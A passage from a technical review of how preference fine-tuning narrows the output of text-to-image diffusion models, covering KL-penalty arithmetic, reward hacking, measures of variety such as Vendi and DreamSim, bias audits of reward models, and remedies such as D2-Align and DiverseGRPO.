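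### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

Developers want some of this narrowing. Suppose 30 per cent of the base model's pictures of doctors show malformed hands, and raters choose well-formed hands 95 per cent of the time. The score gap is 2.94. At a β of 0.5, malformed hands fall to about one picture in 840, while the share of smiling doctors rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. In principle, a fairly strong penalty can therefore remove obvious defects with little effect on most matters of taste.

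But the same β applies to every feature, and the objective doesn't distinguish defects from matters of taste. Once a generator rarely makes malformed hands, further training can improve the score only a little by fixing them. If developers lower β to keep the score rising, most of the extra gain comes from features for which people have only a slight preference, such as the smile.

Removing defects can also cause a skew, even if no rater prefers the trait that becomes more common. For example, half the doctors in a set of pictures might be smiling and half serious, with well-formed hands in 80 per cent of the smiling pictures and 60 per cent of the serious ones. Removing every picture with malformed hands would make the set 57 per cent smiling.

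### Reward hacking

The score can also be wrong about what people like, and training that exploits its errors is called reward hacking. The exponential factor magnifies these errors just as it magnifies real preferences. Suppose a base model makes strongly coloured pictures half the time and people are indifferent to strong colours. If the reward model overrates them by 0.20, training with a β of 0.1 raises their share to 88 per cent.

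Tuning could produce a share of 88 per cent by sharpening a real taste or by exploiting an error in the reward model. We can find out which by asking people whether they prefer the tuned model's pictures, because on balance they should only if tuning has sharpened a real taste. A more accurate reward model would reduce the exploitation of errors, known as reward hacking, but tuning would still sharpen real tastes.

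Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025), in *SEE-DPO*, observed reward hacking in Stable Diffusion 1.5. With D3PO, scores dropped steeply and then climbed quickly, while the pictures became repetitive, noisy and distorted. With SPO, a related method that compares pictures at each denoising step, the model instead got stuck at low scores. Diffusion-DPO didn't show this pattern, which the researchers attribute to its much larger training set. But it also learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, whereas the other two trained on new pictures judged by an automatic scorer, so these results don't isolate the effect of dataset size.

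In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish diversity collapse, in which the pictures lose variety, from semantic collapse, in which they no longer show recognisable content. A model with only diversity collapse could still produce a thousand excellent pictures, all of the same smiling doctor.

### Where real training departs from the formula

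The formula describes a model trained until the objective cannot improve any further. Developers usually stop earlier, so the size of the skew also depends on how long they train. In an idealised case with no KL penalty, each update multiplies every image's probability by exp(score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n updates, the result matches the KL solution with β equal to 1/n. The share of smiling doctors rises from 50 per cent to 55 after one update, 88 after ten and 98 after twenty.

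Stopping early therefore works much like a penalty, even for methods such as DDPO that originally had none. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that, under idealised training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. It attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising the average score itself; a KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because training still moves towards a skewed target.

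Real training can also narrow the output more than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods learn only from pictures the current model makes. If serious doctors have fallen to 2 per cent of the output, a group of eight pictures will contain none about 85 per cent of the time. Without a picture of a serious doctor in the group, the KL penalty can't push the model back toward making them.

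Their experiments show that a KL penalty may help only slightly. They tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and measured variety with DreamSim, which estimates how different pictures look from one another. In version 1.5, variety fell from 0.748 to 0.380 without a penalty and to 0.415 with one. In version 3.5 Medium, it fell from 0.647 to 0.376 without a penalty and to 0.401 with one. The penalty preserved about a tenth of the variety that training removed without it. These figures apply to the penalty strength they chose, and the formula implies that a stronger penalty would preserve more.

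The usual penalty also differs from the one in the formula. The formula compares the probabilities of finished images, whereas the usual penalty is a sum over the denoising steps, as Kang and colleagues explain. Different paths through those steps can lead to the same image, so this penalty can rise when the model changes its path, even if the finished images stay the same.

The starting noise also limits the change. Training normally leaves the distribution of that noise alone, so the formula applies separately to the pictures the model can reach from each starting noise. Suppose half the starting noises lead the base model to a smiling doctor 90 per cent of the time and the other half do so 10 per cent of the time, so that half of its doctors smile overall. At a β of 0.1, the two shares become about 99 and 45 per cent, an average of 72 per cent instead of 88. The more the starting noise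 determines a feature, the less training can change it under a step-by-step penalty of a given strength.

### Other divergences

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, called f-divergences, that measure how far apart two distributions are. The usual penalty averages over the tuned model's pictures. Forward KL averages log(b(x) / p(x)) over the base model's pictures instead, so the charge grows without limit as any type the base model draws disappears. Its solution, as GX-Chen and colleagues give it, is

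p(x) = β · b(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. For the 55 per cent preference and an even base model, these penalties lead to the following shares of smiling doctors.

| β | Usual KL | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 60% |
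| 0.1 | 88% | 81% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 89% | 99% |

Forward KL slows the loss of serious doctors but doesn't stop it. Jensen-Shannon narrows the output more than the usual KL at the same β because it penalises small changes less. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers the preferred type's share under Jensen-Shannon to 85 per cent, close to the usual KL result at 0.1, so comparing divergences at a single β can mislead. When two types score equally, all three divergences preserve the base model's ratio. Xiao and colleagues likewise conclude that switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias inherited from the base model.

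In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SPO under seven penalties and generated images for 400 prompts. The Jensen-Shannon penalty scored highest on all four measures of human preference, and they recommend it as the best compromise between preference and variety. The gaps are small, however. Its average PickScore was 21.635, compared with 21.621 for the usual KL penalty, while scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 1.15.

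Under all seven penalties, the pictures were more alike in content than the base model's. Their similarity, measured with the image-recognition model CLIP, rose from 0.799 to between 0.839 and 0.847, with Jensen-Shannon at the top of that range. But the pictures differed more from one another pixel by pixel. Sun and colleagues interpret the two results as less variety in the main subject and more in detail and structure.

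### Rewarding variety directly

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which removes b(x) from the solution. In the doctor example, the tuned model would then draw smiling doctors 55 per cent of the time, whatever the base model did. But the base model also keeps the output meaningful, so their practical version restores the KL penalty for answers to which the base model gives a low probability. In a test on the language model Llama-2-7B, their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but perplexity, a measure of text quality on which lower is better, worsened from 4.82 to 5.64.

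For image generators, Shekhar and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add an entropy bonus of strength γ, which they call self-entropy regularisation. The solution becomes

p(x) = b(x)^(1/(1+γ)) · exp( r(x) / (β(1+γ)) ) / Z

The first factor flattens the base model's distribution, which reduces the advantage of common pictures. The second has the same effect as a larger β. If the base model draws smiling doctors 80 per cent of the time, β is 0.1 and γ is 3, the tuned model draws them 70 per cent of the time instead of 97. Flattening the base model without raising β would give 91 per cent, so in this example most of the difference comes from the stronger penalty.

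Shekhar and colleagues added the bonus to D3PO, Diffusion-DPO and SPO, and PickScore and ImageReward scores rose for all three. The average pixel difference between pictures of the same prompt rose from 0.246 to 0.305 for D3PO, compared with 0.375 for untuned Stable Diffusion. It also rose for Diffusion-DPO but fell slightly for SPO, from 0.445 to 0.438. Ten people who compared the pictures still found more variety with the bonus for all three methods.

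The researchers avoided content-based measures because pictures made from the same prompt tend to score as similar even when they look different. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, pixel differences grew while the content became less varied. The pixel figures therefore can't show whether the bonus brought back different doctors or only different backgrounds and lighting. The evidence on that question comes from the judgement of ten people.

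## How can one tell that the output has changed?

To find out what tuning has changed, researchers give the base model and the tuned model the same prompts, generate many pictures with each, and compare the two sets. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the number of denoising steps, any program that rewrites the prompts, and guidance, a setting that controls how closely the model follows the prompt. Strong guidance makes pictures more alike even without tuning, so comparing two models at different guidance strengths would mix the effect of guidance with the effect of tuning.

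### Before and after

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, made 1,000 pictures with a face generator, tuned it on aesthetic scores with DDPO, and made 1,000 more. They used the same seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, so both models began from the same noise. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58. The researchers then plotted all the pictures by their CLIP embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when pictures have similar content. The tuned model's pictures clustered around the base model's highest-scoring picture. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions can distort distances, so the plot is better as an illustration of the loss of variety than as a measurement of it.

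Barceló and colleagues also looked for the denoising steps responsible for the change. They started images with the tuned model and switched to the base model partway through. The tuned model influenced the result most in the earliest, noisiest steps.

Checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training, show when a change began. They also allow fair comparisons between training methods, because a method that has raised the reward less may simply have changed the model less. When Kang and colleagues removed one component of their own method, variety rose from 0.58 to 0.62 on DreamSim, but the aesthetic score fell from 7.87 to 7.10. In their main experiments they therefore plotted variety against reward throughout training and compared methods at equal reward.

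Training is also random. Kang and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and one rival method ended training with an average DreamSim variety of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs, so some runs must have kept far more variety than others. Making more pictures with a single tuned model would not reveal this difference, so testing a training method requires several training runs as well as many pictures.

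### One prompt or many

A generator can lose variety within a prompt or across prompts. If it draws the same doctor a thousand times, it has lost variety within that prompt, even if its pictures for other prompts look nothing like that doctor. Another generator might draw a thousand different doctors but give every picture the same soft light and glossy finish, even when the prompt asks for a woodcut or a blurry snapshot. Researchers need to run one prompt with many seeds to detect the repeated doctor, but they need many prompts that ask for different things to detect the uniform finish, as the benchmark DivGenBench does.

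Averages over many prompts can hide a skew. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure the overall balance of categories with a Fairness Score:

F = 1 − [ sum of |p(d) − 1/D| ] / [ 2(1 − 1/D) ]

Here D is the number of categories and p(d) is the share of pictures in category d, pooled over all prompts. F is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when every picture falls into one category. If a generator draws only men for "doctor" and only women for "nurse", in equal numbers, F is 1, even though each prompt scored separately would get 0.

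The score also doesn't show the direction of a skew. A base model that draws men 80 per cent of the time and a tuned model that draws women 80 per cent of the time both score 0.4. Anyone looking for the effects of tuning therefore needs the shares themselves for each prompt.

Onoda and colleagues also measure coverage, which asks whether each category appears at all in a small batch for one prompt. If a category has probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in M pictures is

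1 − (1 − q)^M

A category that makes up 11 per cent of the output appears in about 75 per cent of batches of 12 pictures. If tuning cuts its share to 1 per cent, it appears in about 11 per cent of such batches. Its share of the pooled output would fall by only ten points, but most users who look at a dozen pictures would no longer see it.

### Measures of variety

The simplest measure of variety is the mean pairwise distance. A program measures how different two pictures are, repeats this for every pair in the set, and takes the average. A set of a hundred pictures has 4,950 pairs.

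The result depends on how the program defines distance. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares an image-recognition network's responses at matching positions in the two pictures, so moving the doctor from left to right produces a large distance. CLIP distance depends more on what the pictures show than on where it appears. DreamSim was trained to match people's judgements of similarity. Different measures can give conflicting results. For example, Sun and colleagues found more difference between pixels but less between CLIP embeddings.

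The Vendi score estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. The calculation has three steps:

1. Make a table K of the similarity between every two pictures, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different.
2. Divide K by the number of pictures n and find its eigenvalues, numbers that show how the similarities group together. They add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, −sum of λ · log λ, and take its exponential.

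For four identical pictures, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The entropy is zero, so the score is 1. Two pairs of identical pictures, with the pairs completely different from each other, give eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 and a score of 2. Four completely different pictures give four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4.

| Four pictures | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
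| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All different | 1 | 4 |

The mean distance and the Vendi score can give different results when pictures fall into clusters. Suppose a tuned model makes two pairs of identical pictures, with a distance of 0.9 between one pair and the other. The mean distance is 0.6, and the Vendi score is 2.0. Four pictures that all lie 0.6 apart have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of 3.3. A model that has collapsed onto a few very different pictures can therefore look varied if researchers report only the mean distance.

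The Vendi score can't exceed the number of pictures, so the comparison needs the same number from each model. Like the mean distance, it also depends on the similarity measure. Neither the score nor the distance distinguishes useful variety from damage, so a model that distorts every face differently can score well on both. Kang and colleagues tracked how well the pictures matched their prompts as well as how varied they were, which would expose such a model.

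### Counting a skew

To check whether the doctors in the pictures have become younger or more often male, researchers usually run an attribute classifier, a program that labels each picture, and compare the shares of each label before and after fine-tuning. Measures of variety don't show these changes.

The number of pictures they need depends on the size of the change. Suppose tuning raises the share of smiling doctors from 50 to 60 per cent. Researchers typically want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the power of the test) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of pictures from each model is then approximately

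n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. In this case n is about 385.

| Change in share | Pictures needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 5% to 10% | 432 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,316 |

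The formula treats all the pictures as independent. If both models start from the same noise, researchers can compare the pictures in pairs, and they often need fewer pictures. Suppose 15 per cent of the doctors change from serious to smiling, 5 per cent change the other way, and the rest keep their expression. About 155 pairs are enough to detect the same ten-point rise. If tuning has changed the pictures so much that the shared noise no longer matters, the number of pairs needed goes back up to nearly 400.

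Testing many attributes raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers check 20 unrelated attributes at the 5 per cent level and tuning has changed none of them, they have a 64 per cent chance of wrongly finding at least one skew. They can compensate by testing each attribute at the 0.25 per cent level, but in the example they would then need about 730 pictures from each model instead of 385.

Classifier errors also distort the comparison. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for both smiling and serious doctors, a rise in smiling doctors from 50 to 60 per cent would appear as a rise from 50 to 58 per cent, and detecting this smaller change takes about 605 pictures. More pictures don't help if the classifier's error rates differ between the two models. For example, suppose half the doctors are women both before and after tuning. If the classifier mistakes 5 per cent of the base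 model's women for men, but 25 per cent of the tuned model's because their faces or lighting look different, the measured share of women falls from 47.5 to 37.5 per cent although the true share hasn't changed. People can catch this by labelling a sample of pictures from each model by hand.

Race and gender are especially difficult to label because the person in a generated picture has neither, so a label can only record which group the picture resembles. Abdel Magid and colleagues based their labels on the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of real people who reported their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the portraits for each of eight combinations (Asian, Black, Latino or White, and female or male), then gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. The method has no category for mixed or unclear cases, so an ambiguous face still gets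 one of the eight labels. The researchers had also tried skin tone, but it varied too much with lighting and shading and didn't capture features such as hair texture. Onoda and colleagues used five race categories and note that these leave out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people, among others.

A classifier may also share the bias that researchers are using it to measure. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to supply the labels, but CLIP was also one of the scoring models under test, and PickScore and HPS v2 both began as versions of CLIP. Raising such a score could conceivably move a picture's embedding towards another group's average without changing the face much. Onoda and colleagues partly avoided this overlap by using three automatic evaluators, two of which played no role in training. Evaluators trained on similar pictures can still make the same errors, so agreement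 between them is weaker evidence than a check by people.

### Auditing a reward model before training

Developers can look for signs of trouble before they tune a generator by testing the reward model on counterfactual image sets, which are groups of pictures that are as alike as possible except in one attribute. If the reward model measures only quality, the pictures in a set should get nearly the same score.

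Abdel Magid and colleagues used three such collections. CausalFace has faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in occupations and other settings. The researchers paired the pictures with prompts about personality, status and occupation, and put all the scores on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt they then fitted the regression

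score = b₀ + b₁ · race + b₂ · gender + b₃ · (race × gender) + error

Suppose the average score is 0.3 for men of group A, 0.4 for women of group A, 0.1 for men of group B and −0.2 for women of group B. Compared with men of group A, women of group A score 0.1 higher and men of group B score 0.2 lower. If these two effects simply added, women of group B would score 0.2. Their actual score is 0.4 lower than that, so b₃ is −0.4. An audit that tested race and gender separately would miss this difference.

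The researchers also ranked the pictures within each set and averaged the ranks for each group. Average ranks can show a small but consistent preference, and such a preference is enough to produce full-strength updates in group-relative training. The size of the gap matters more for methods that use the raw score. To estimate a skew with the KL-penalty formula, developers would have to convert the gap back to the reward model's own scale and divide it by β.

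The pictures in a set are never perfectly matched. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that they can also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details, and a reward model may respond to those. The setting also matters. Gender made less difference to the scores in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace, possibly because a uniform or a workplace gives the reward model other evidence about the person's job. An audit that uses only faces may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary pictures.

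They also audited the reward models with noise optimisation, which required starting pictures of particular groups. For 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, they searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. The search sometimes failed, so the groups were unequal in size. They then raised each picture's score over 100 rounds and labelled the person again.

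The researchers used two controls. In some runs they lowered the score instead, to see whether the changes reversed. In others they replaced the reward model with a formula based on fine detail in the image, which involved no training on pictures of people. Changes that appear with a reward model but not with this formula are unlikely to come from the optimisation alone. The audit found consistent differences by race and gender, but the researchers didn't fine-tune a generator to see whether it would show them too.

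### Finding skews that nobody listed

Classifiers and counterfactual sets cover only the attributes that someone thought to test. If tuning makes a model draw a window behind every doctor, a study of race and gender won't detect the change.

*OpenBias* (2024) uses a language model to choose the attributes. Given a caption, the model lists attributes that the caption doesn't specify and possible values for each. The generator then makes many pictures for the caption from different seeds, and a second model answers a question about each one, such as whether the doctor is a man or a woman. The severity of a bias depends on the entropy of the answers, and is lowest when all the values are equally common and highest when one value appears every time.

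The method tends to find features that dominate the pictures, and only if the language model proposes them. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts that lead to one-sided pictures, ran OpenBias on 200 of these prompts and got only 19 different kinds of bias in total. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", OpenBias considered the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the caption already specified them. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias detected biases with 31.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.6 per cent for its own method. However, that test was not independent, and it included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to detect.

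*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) compares pictures for a prompt with pictures for counterfactual prompts, which each change one feature in the wording. If the pictures for "a doctor" share many more concepts with those for "a male doctor" than with those for "a female doctor", the generator leans towards men. *TIBET* scores each counterfactual for this association and measures bias by how uneven the scores are. It looks for incidental correlations as well as social stereotypes. The public dataset contains 100 prompts, with 48 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each prompt and each counterfactual. That is enough for a broad search for large skews, but a before-and-after test with 48 pictures from each model would reliably detect a rise in a feature's share of the pictures from 50 per cent only if it reached about 77 per cent.

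Concept2Concept, an earlier method by some of the researchers behind the reward-model audit, examines which concepts occur together in training data or in a generator's output. It can reveal content that counting smiles or skin tones would miss. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that it revealed child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset, even though the dataset's creators had tried to keep harmful content out.

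Preference fine-tuning can also make rare features disappear, which a search for dominant ones will easily miss. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, look for rare features inside the generator. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the generator's internal activity into separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature gets the score

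distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. Frequency is the share of pictures in which the feature is active, and distinctiveness is how far the pictures that activate it most lie from the average picture in CLIP embeddings. A distinctive feature (0.8) that is rarely active (0.05) scores 0.76. An equally rare feature with a distinctiveness of 0.1, which may be only noise, scores about 0.10.

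In pictures of doctors by SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the method picked out women, framed portraits and medical charts in the background. In FLUX.1-schnell it found masked doctors and women with curly or afro-textured hair. Across two sets of prompts, the features it found appeared in about 20 per cent of pictures, compared with about 94 per cent for those that OpenBias found. The OpenBias figures are the same to three decimal places for both generators, which is unlikely if the researchers measured them separately. Sreelatha and colleagues also asked 25 people to count the rare features in sets of ten pictures. On average, each feature appeared in 1.2 of the ten pictures of doctors, 0.7 of the ten of chief executives and 2.6 of the ten of sheriffs.

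RAIGen can find only features that the generator still represents, so running it on a tuned model alone would miss anything that tuning had removed entirely. It is safer to run it on the base model to list rare features, then count those features in new pictures from both models. New pictures are needed because a search through thousands of features will always find some that differ between the models by chance.

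### When the base model is secret

A measure of bias should at least detect a bias introduced on purpose. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested theirs by comparing four generators with two deliberately biased variants of each. They measured how unevenly objects were distributed across the pictures, how far the objects in a picture departed from those in the prompt, and how often the generator missed what the prompt asked for.

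*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applies the same measures to public models and finds a trade-off between transferring an artistic style and perceived bias. But many of these models were fine-tuned on a style, such as animation or photorealism, rather than on human preferences, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of preferences. To isolate that effect, outsiders need versions of a model from immediately before and after preference fine-tuning.

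Companies that sell access to a generator rarely release the version from before preference fine-tuning. Outsiders can still send prompts and count what comes back, and *TIBET* works with any generator that accepts a prompt. They have to record refusals separately, because a refused request produces no picture to classify. With enough pictures, they can establish that a system draws mostly young doctors, but not whether it did so before fine-tuning. Comparing it with the company's previous version doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, since other parts of the system may also have changed. Researchers can instead tune an open model on a public reward model and look for the same pattern. If they find it, preference fine-tuning could plausibly explain the commercial system's output, though the company may have used different data, a different reward model or a different penalty.

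## Do the images become more alike, and can that be avoided?

In most published tests, a generator's pictures become more alike after preference fine-tuning. Faces resemble one another, objects sit in the same places, and a single glossy look replaces the styles that the prompts ask for. Researchers have proposed changing the reward, protecting the early denoising steps, or rewarding a set of pictures for its variety. These remedies generally preserve some of the variety, but how much depends on how variety is measured.

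### PPO and LOOP

One method can raise the score further than another and still lose less variety, as Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) report in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 on aesthetic scores with two policy-gradient methods. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in the clipped form that DDPO uses, and the other was their own method, leave-one-out PPO (LOOP).

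LOOP makes K pictures for each training prompt and gives each one the advantage

advantage = score − average score of the other K − 1 pictures

If four pictures score 5, 6, 7 and 8, subtracting the average of the other three scores gives the best picture 8 − 6 = 2 and the worst 5 − 7 = −2. PPO instead makes one picture at a time and subtracts a running average of scores from earlier rounds, when the model was different.

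Gupta and colleagues plotted reward against variety for pictures of a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah, measuring variety as the average CLIP distance between pictures. PPO's pictures were the least varied for every animal. LOOP with four pictures per prompt had the highest reward and more variety than PPO, and both reward and variety increased with the number of pictures per prompt. In a separate test on validation prompts, LOOP with four pictures had an average aesthetic score of 7.71, compared with 6.68 for PPO.

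The researchers suggest that comparing pictures made from the same prompt reinforces several good kinds of picture instead of just one. Their experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, because LOOP with K at 4 also makes four times as many pictures per prompt, which takes longer and makes each update less random. Random updates can narrow a model's output even when the reward favours no output over another, as GX-Chen and colleagues found with their model that wrote 1s and 2s, so steadier updates could account for some of the difference.

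The leave-one-out advantage always equals K/(K − 1) times the gap between a picture's score and the group's average. With K fixed, LOOP therefore uses the same advantage as GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant factor. Gupta and colleagues compared LOOP and GRPO only on reward, where LOOP finished slightly ahead, so we can't tell from their results whether leaving out that division preserves variety. Their plot of variety shows that LOOP's pictures were more varied than PPO's, but it omits the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety either method lost.

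### Faces, styles, layouts and tones

Chen, Hu and colleagues did include the base model in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They built DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety.

| Kind of variety | What the prompts ask for | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, sex and facial features | How similar the faces are to a face-recognition network |
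| Style | Scenes in 27 styles of painting | How much of a collection of real paintings the pictures come close to |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one of 80 kinds | How little the objects' positions overlap between pictures of the same prompt |
| Tone | Scenes with a stated brightness, contrast or saturation | How widely these three quantities vary across the pictures |

Only the layout measure compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other three compare pictures made from prompts that ask for different things, so a model scores badly if it ignores the prompts.

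Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1, an update of HPS v2, and then on a combination of HPS v2.1 and CLIP, which rewards images that closely match the prompt. They used three existing methods and their own, D2-Align. Lower is better for face similarity, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Model | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone | HPS v2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
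| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D2-Align, HPS v2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 |
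| SRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| D2-Align, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 | 0.314 |

With HPS v2.1 alone, Flow-GRPO raised the reward most and lost the most variety. Its style score fell by three quarters, its tone score by 59 per cent and its layout score by 31 per cent. Adding CLIP to the reward reduced Flow-GRPO's losses on all four measures. It also reduced DanceGRPO's losses on three, but lowered DanceGRPO's style score further, from 0.130 to 0.108.

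People also noticed the loss of variety. The researchers showed 20 people 80 sets of pictures and asked which of five models best produced the requested variety without repetition. For tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent of the time and DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent for the untuned model and the 20 per cent expected by chance.

The version of SRPO trained on HPS v2.1 beats the base model on three of the four measures, so it seems to avoid the problem, but it also scores lower than the base model on HPS v2.1, the reward it was trained to raise. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO tuned the generator for 300 steps, while SRPO and D2-Align tuned it for 20. The methods work differently, so their steps are not equivalent, but some of the models may have kept their variety simply by changing less.

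The table contains one comparison at an equal score. D2-Align trained on HPS v2.1 alone and Flow-GRPO trained on the combined reward both reach 0.343, and D2-Align's images are more varied on all four measures. The comparison is imperfect because the rewards differ, but a smaller gain in the score can't explain D2-Align's advantage.

### Correcting the reward

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to biases in the reward model. HPS v2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt is for something plain. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, bringing it closer to people's judgement.

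The trick works because HPS v2.1 converts the picture and the prompt into embeddings and scores how similar they are. Changing the prompt's embedding changes which pictures score well. D2-Align therefore replaces the hand-picked word with a learned list of numbers, b, in four stages:

1. Keep the generator fixed. Add b to the prompt's embedding e to get e₊, subtract b from e to get e₋, and rescale both to length 1.
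2. Compute the corrected embedding, e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋). Without the rescaling, this would equal e + 2b.
3. Adjust b for 3,000 steps so that the fixed generator's pictures score as highly as possible against the corrected embedding.
4. Fix b, and tune the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

The researchers present b as a way to remove the reward model's bias, but the third stage suggests that D2-Align may also work partly like a KL penalty. Since b raises the scores of pictures that the base model already makes, the corrected reward probably favours pictures that look like them.

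To test the correction more directly, the researchers trained DanceGRPO again with the same settings, changing only the reward, which used the b they had already learned. The style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, while face similarity fell back to 0.278, about the same as before tuning. But the ordinary HPS v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319. The base model scores 0.310, so the correction removed about four fifths of the gain. Other automatic scores were also close to the base model's. ImageReward was 1.677 instead of 1.670, and the aesthetic score was slightly lower, at 6.353 instead of 6.417. The model had recovered its variety, but by these measures it was hardly better than the base model.

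The full D2-Align method did better, with an ImageReward score of 1.771. When 20 people compared pictures from five models for 100 prompts, they chose D2-Align's as the best overall 48.2 per cent of the time. Its GenEval score, which measures how accurately a model draws the requested objects, fell slightly from 0.663 to 0.636, while the scores for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO fell to about 0.52. D2-Align also needs the extra 3,000 steps to learn b, and a developer who changes the reward model has to repeat them.

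### Protecting the early steps

Barceló and colleagues found that a tuned model influences the result most in the earliest denoising steps. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety depends on those steps by making groups of pictures that shared the first part of denoising and then continued separately. The longer the shared part, the more alike the pictures were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the increase in similarity.

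The usual KL penalty is weakest in exactly those steps. At each step, it charges the tuned model for shifting the predicted image away from the base model's prediction:

penalty = shift² / (2 · σ² · step size)

Here σ² measures how much fresh noise the sampler adds. In Flow-GRPO it is proportional to t/(1 − t), where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). This ratio falls from 9 at t = 0.9 to 1/9 at t = 0.1, so the penalty for the same shift is 81 times as large near the end, when only fine detail remains, as near the beginning, when the layout takes shape.

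DiverseGRPO removes the division by σ² and applies a penalty of shift²/2 in the first four steps. Later steps have no penalty, so training can change texture and detail freely. The researchers trained with ten steps per picture on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six on FLUX.1-dev. Extending the penalty to more steps preserved more variety, but the benefit was limited and it required more computation.

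*ImageReFL* (2025) uses the same difference between early and late steps when it generates pictures. The base model handles the early steps and the tuned model handles the later ones. This should combine the base model's range of poses and layouts with the tuned model's finish. Liu and colleagues object in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that methods of this kind depend on hand-chosen settings and don't address the collapse that happens in training. The method also needs both models, and it loses most of what the generator learned about layout from tuning. If the base model tends to draw two dogs when a user asks for three, the mistake is probably in place before the tuned model takes over.

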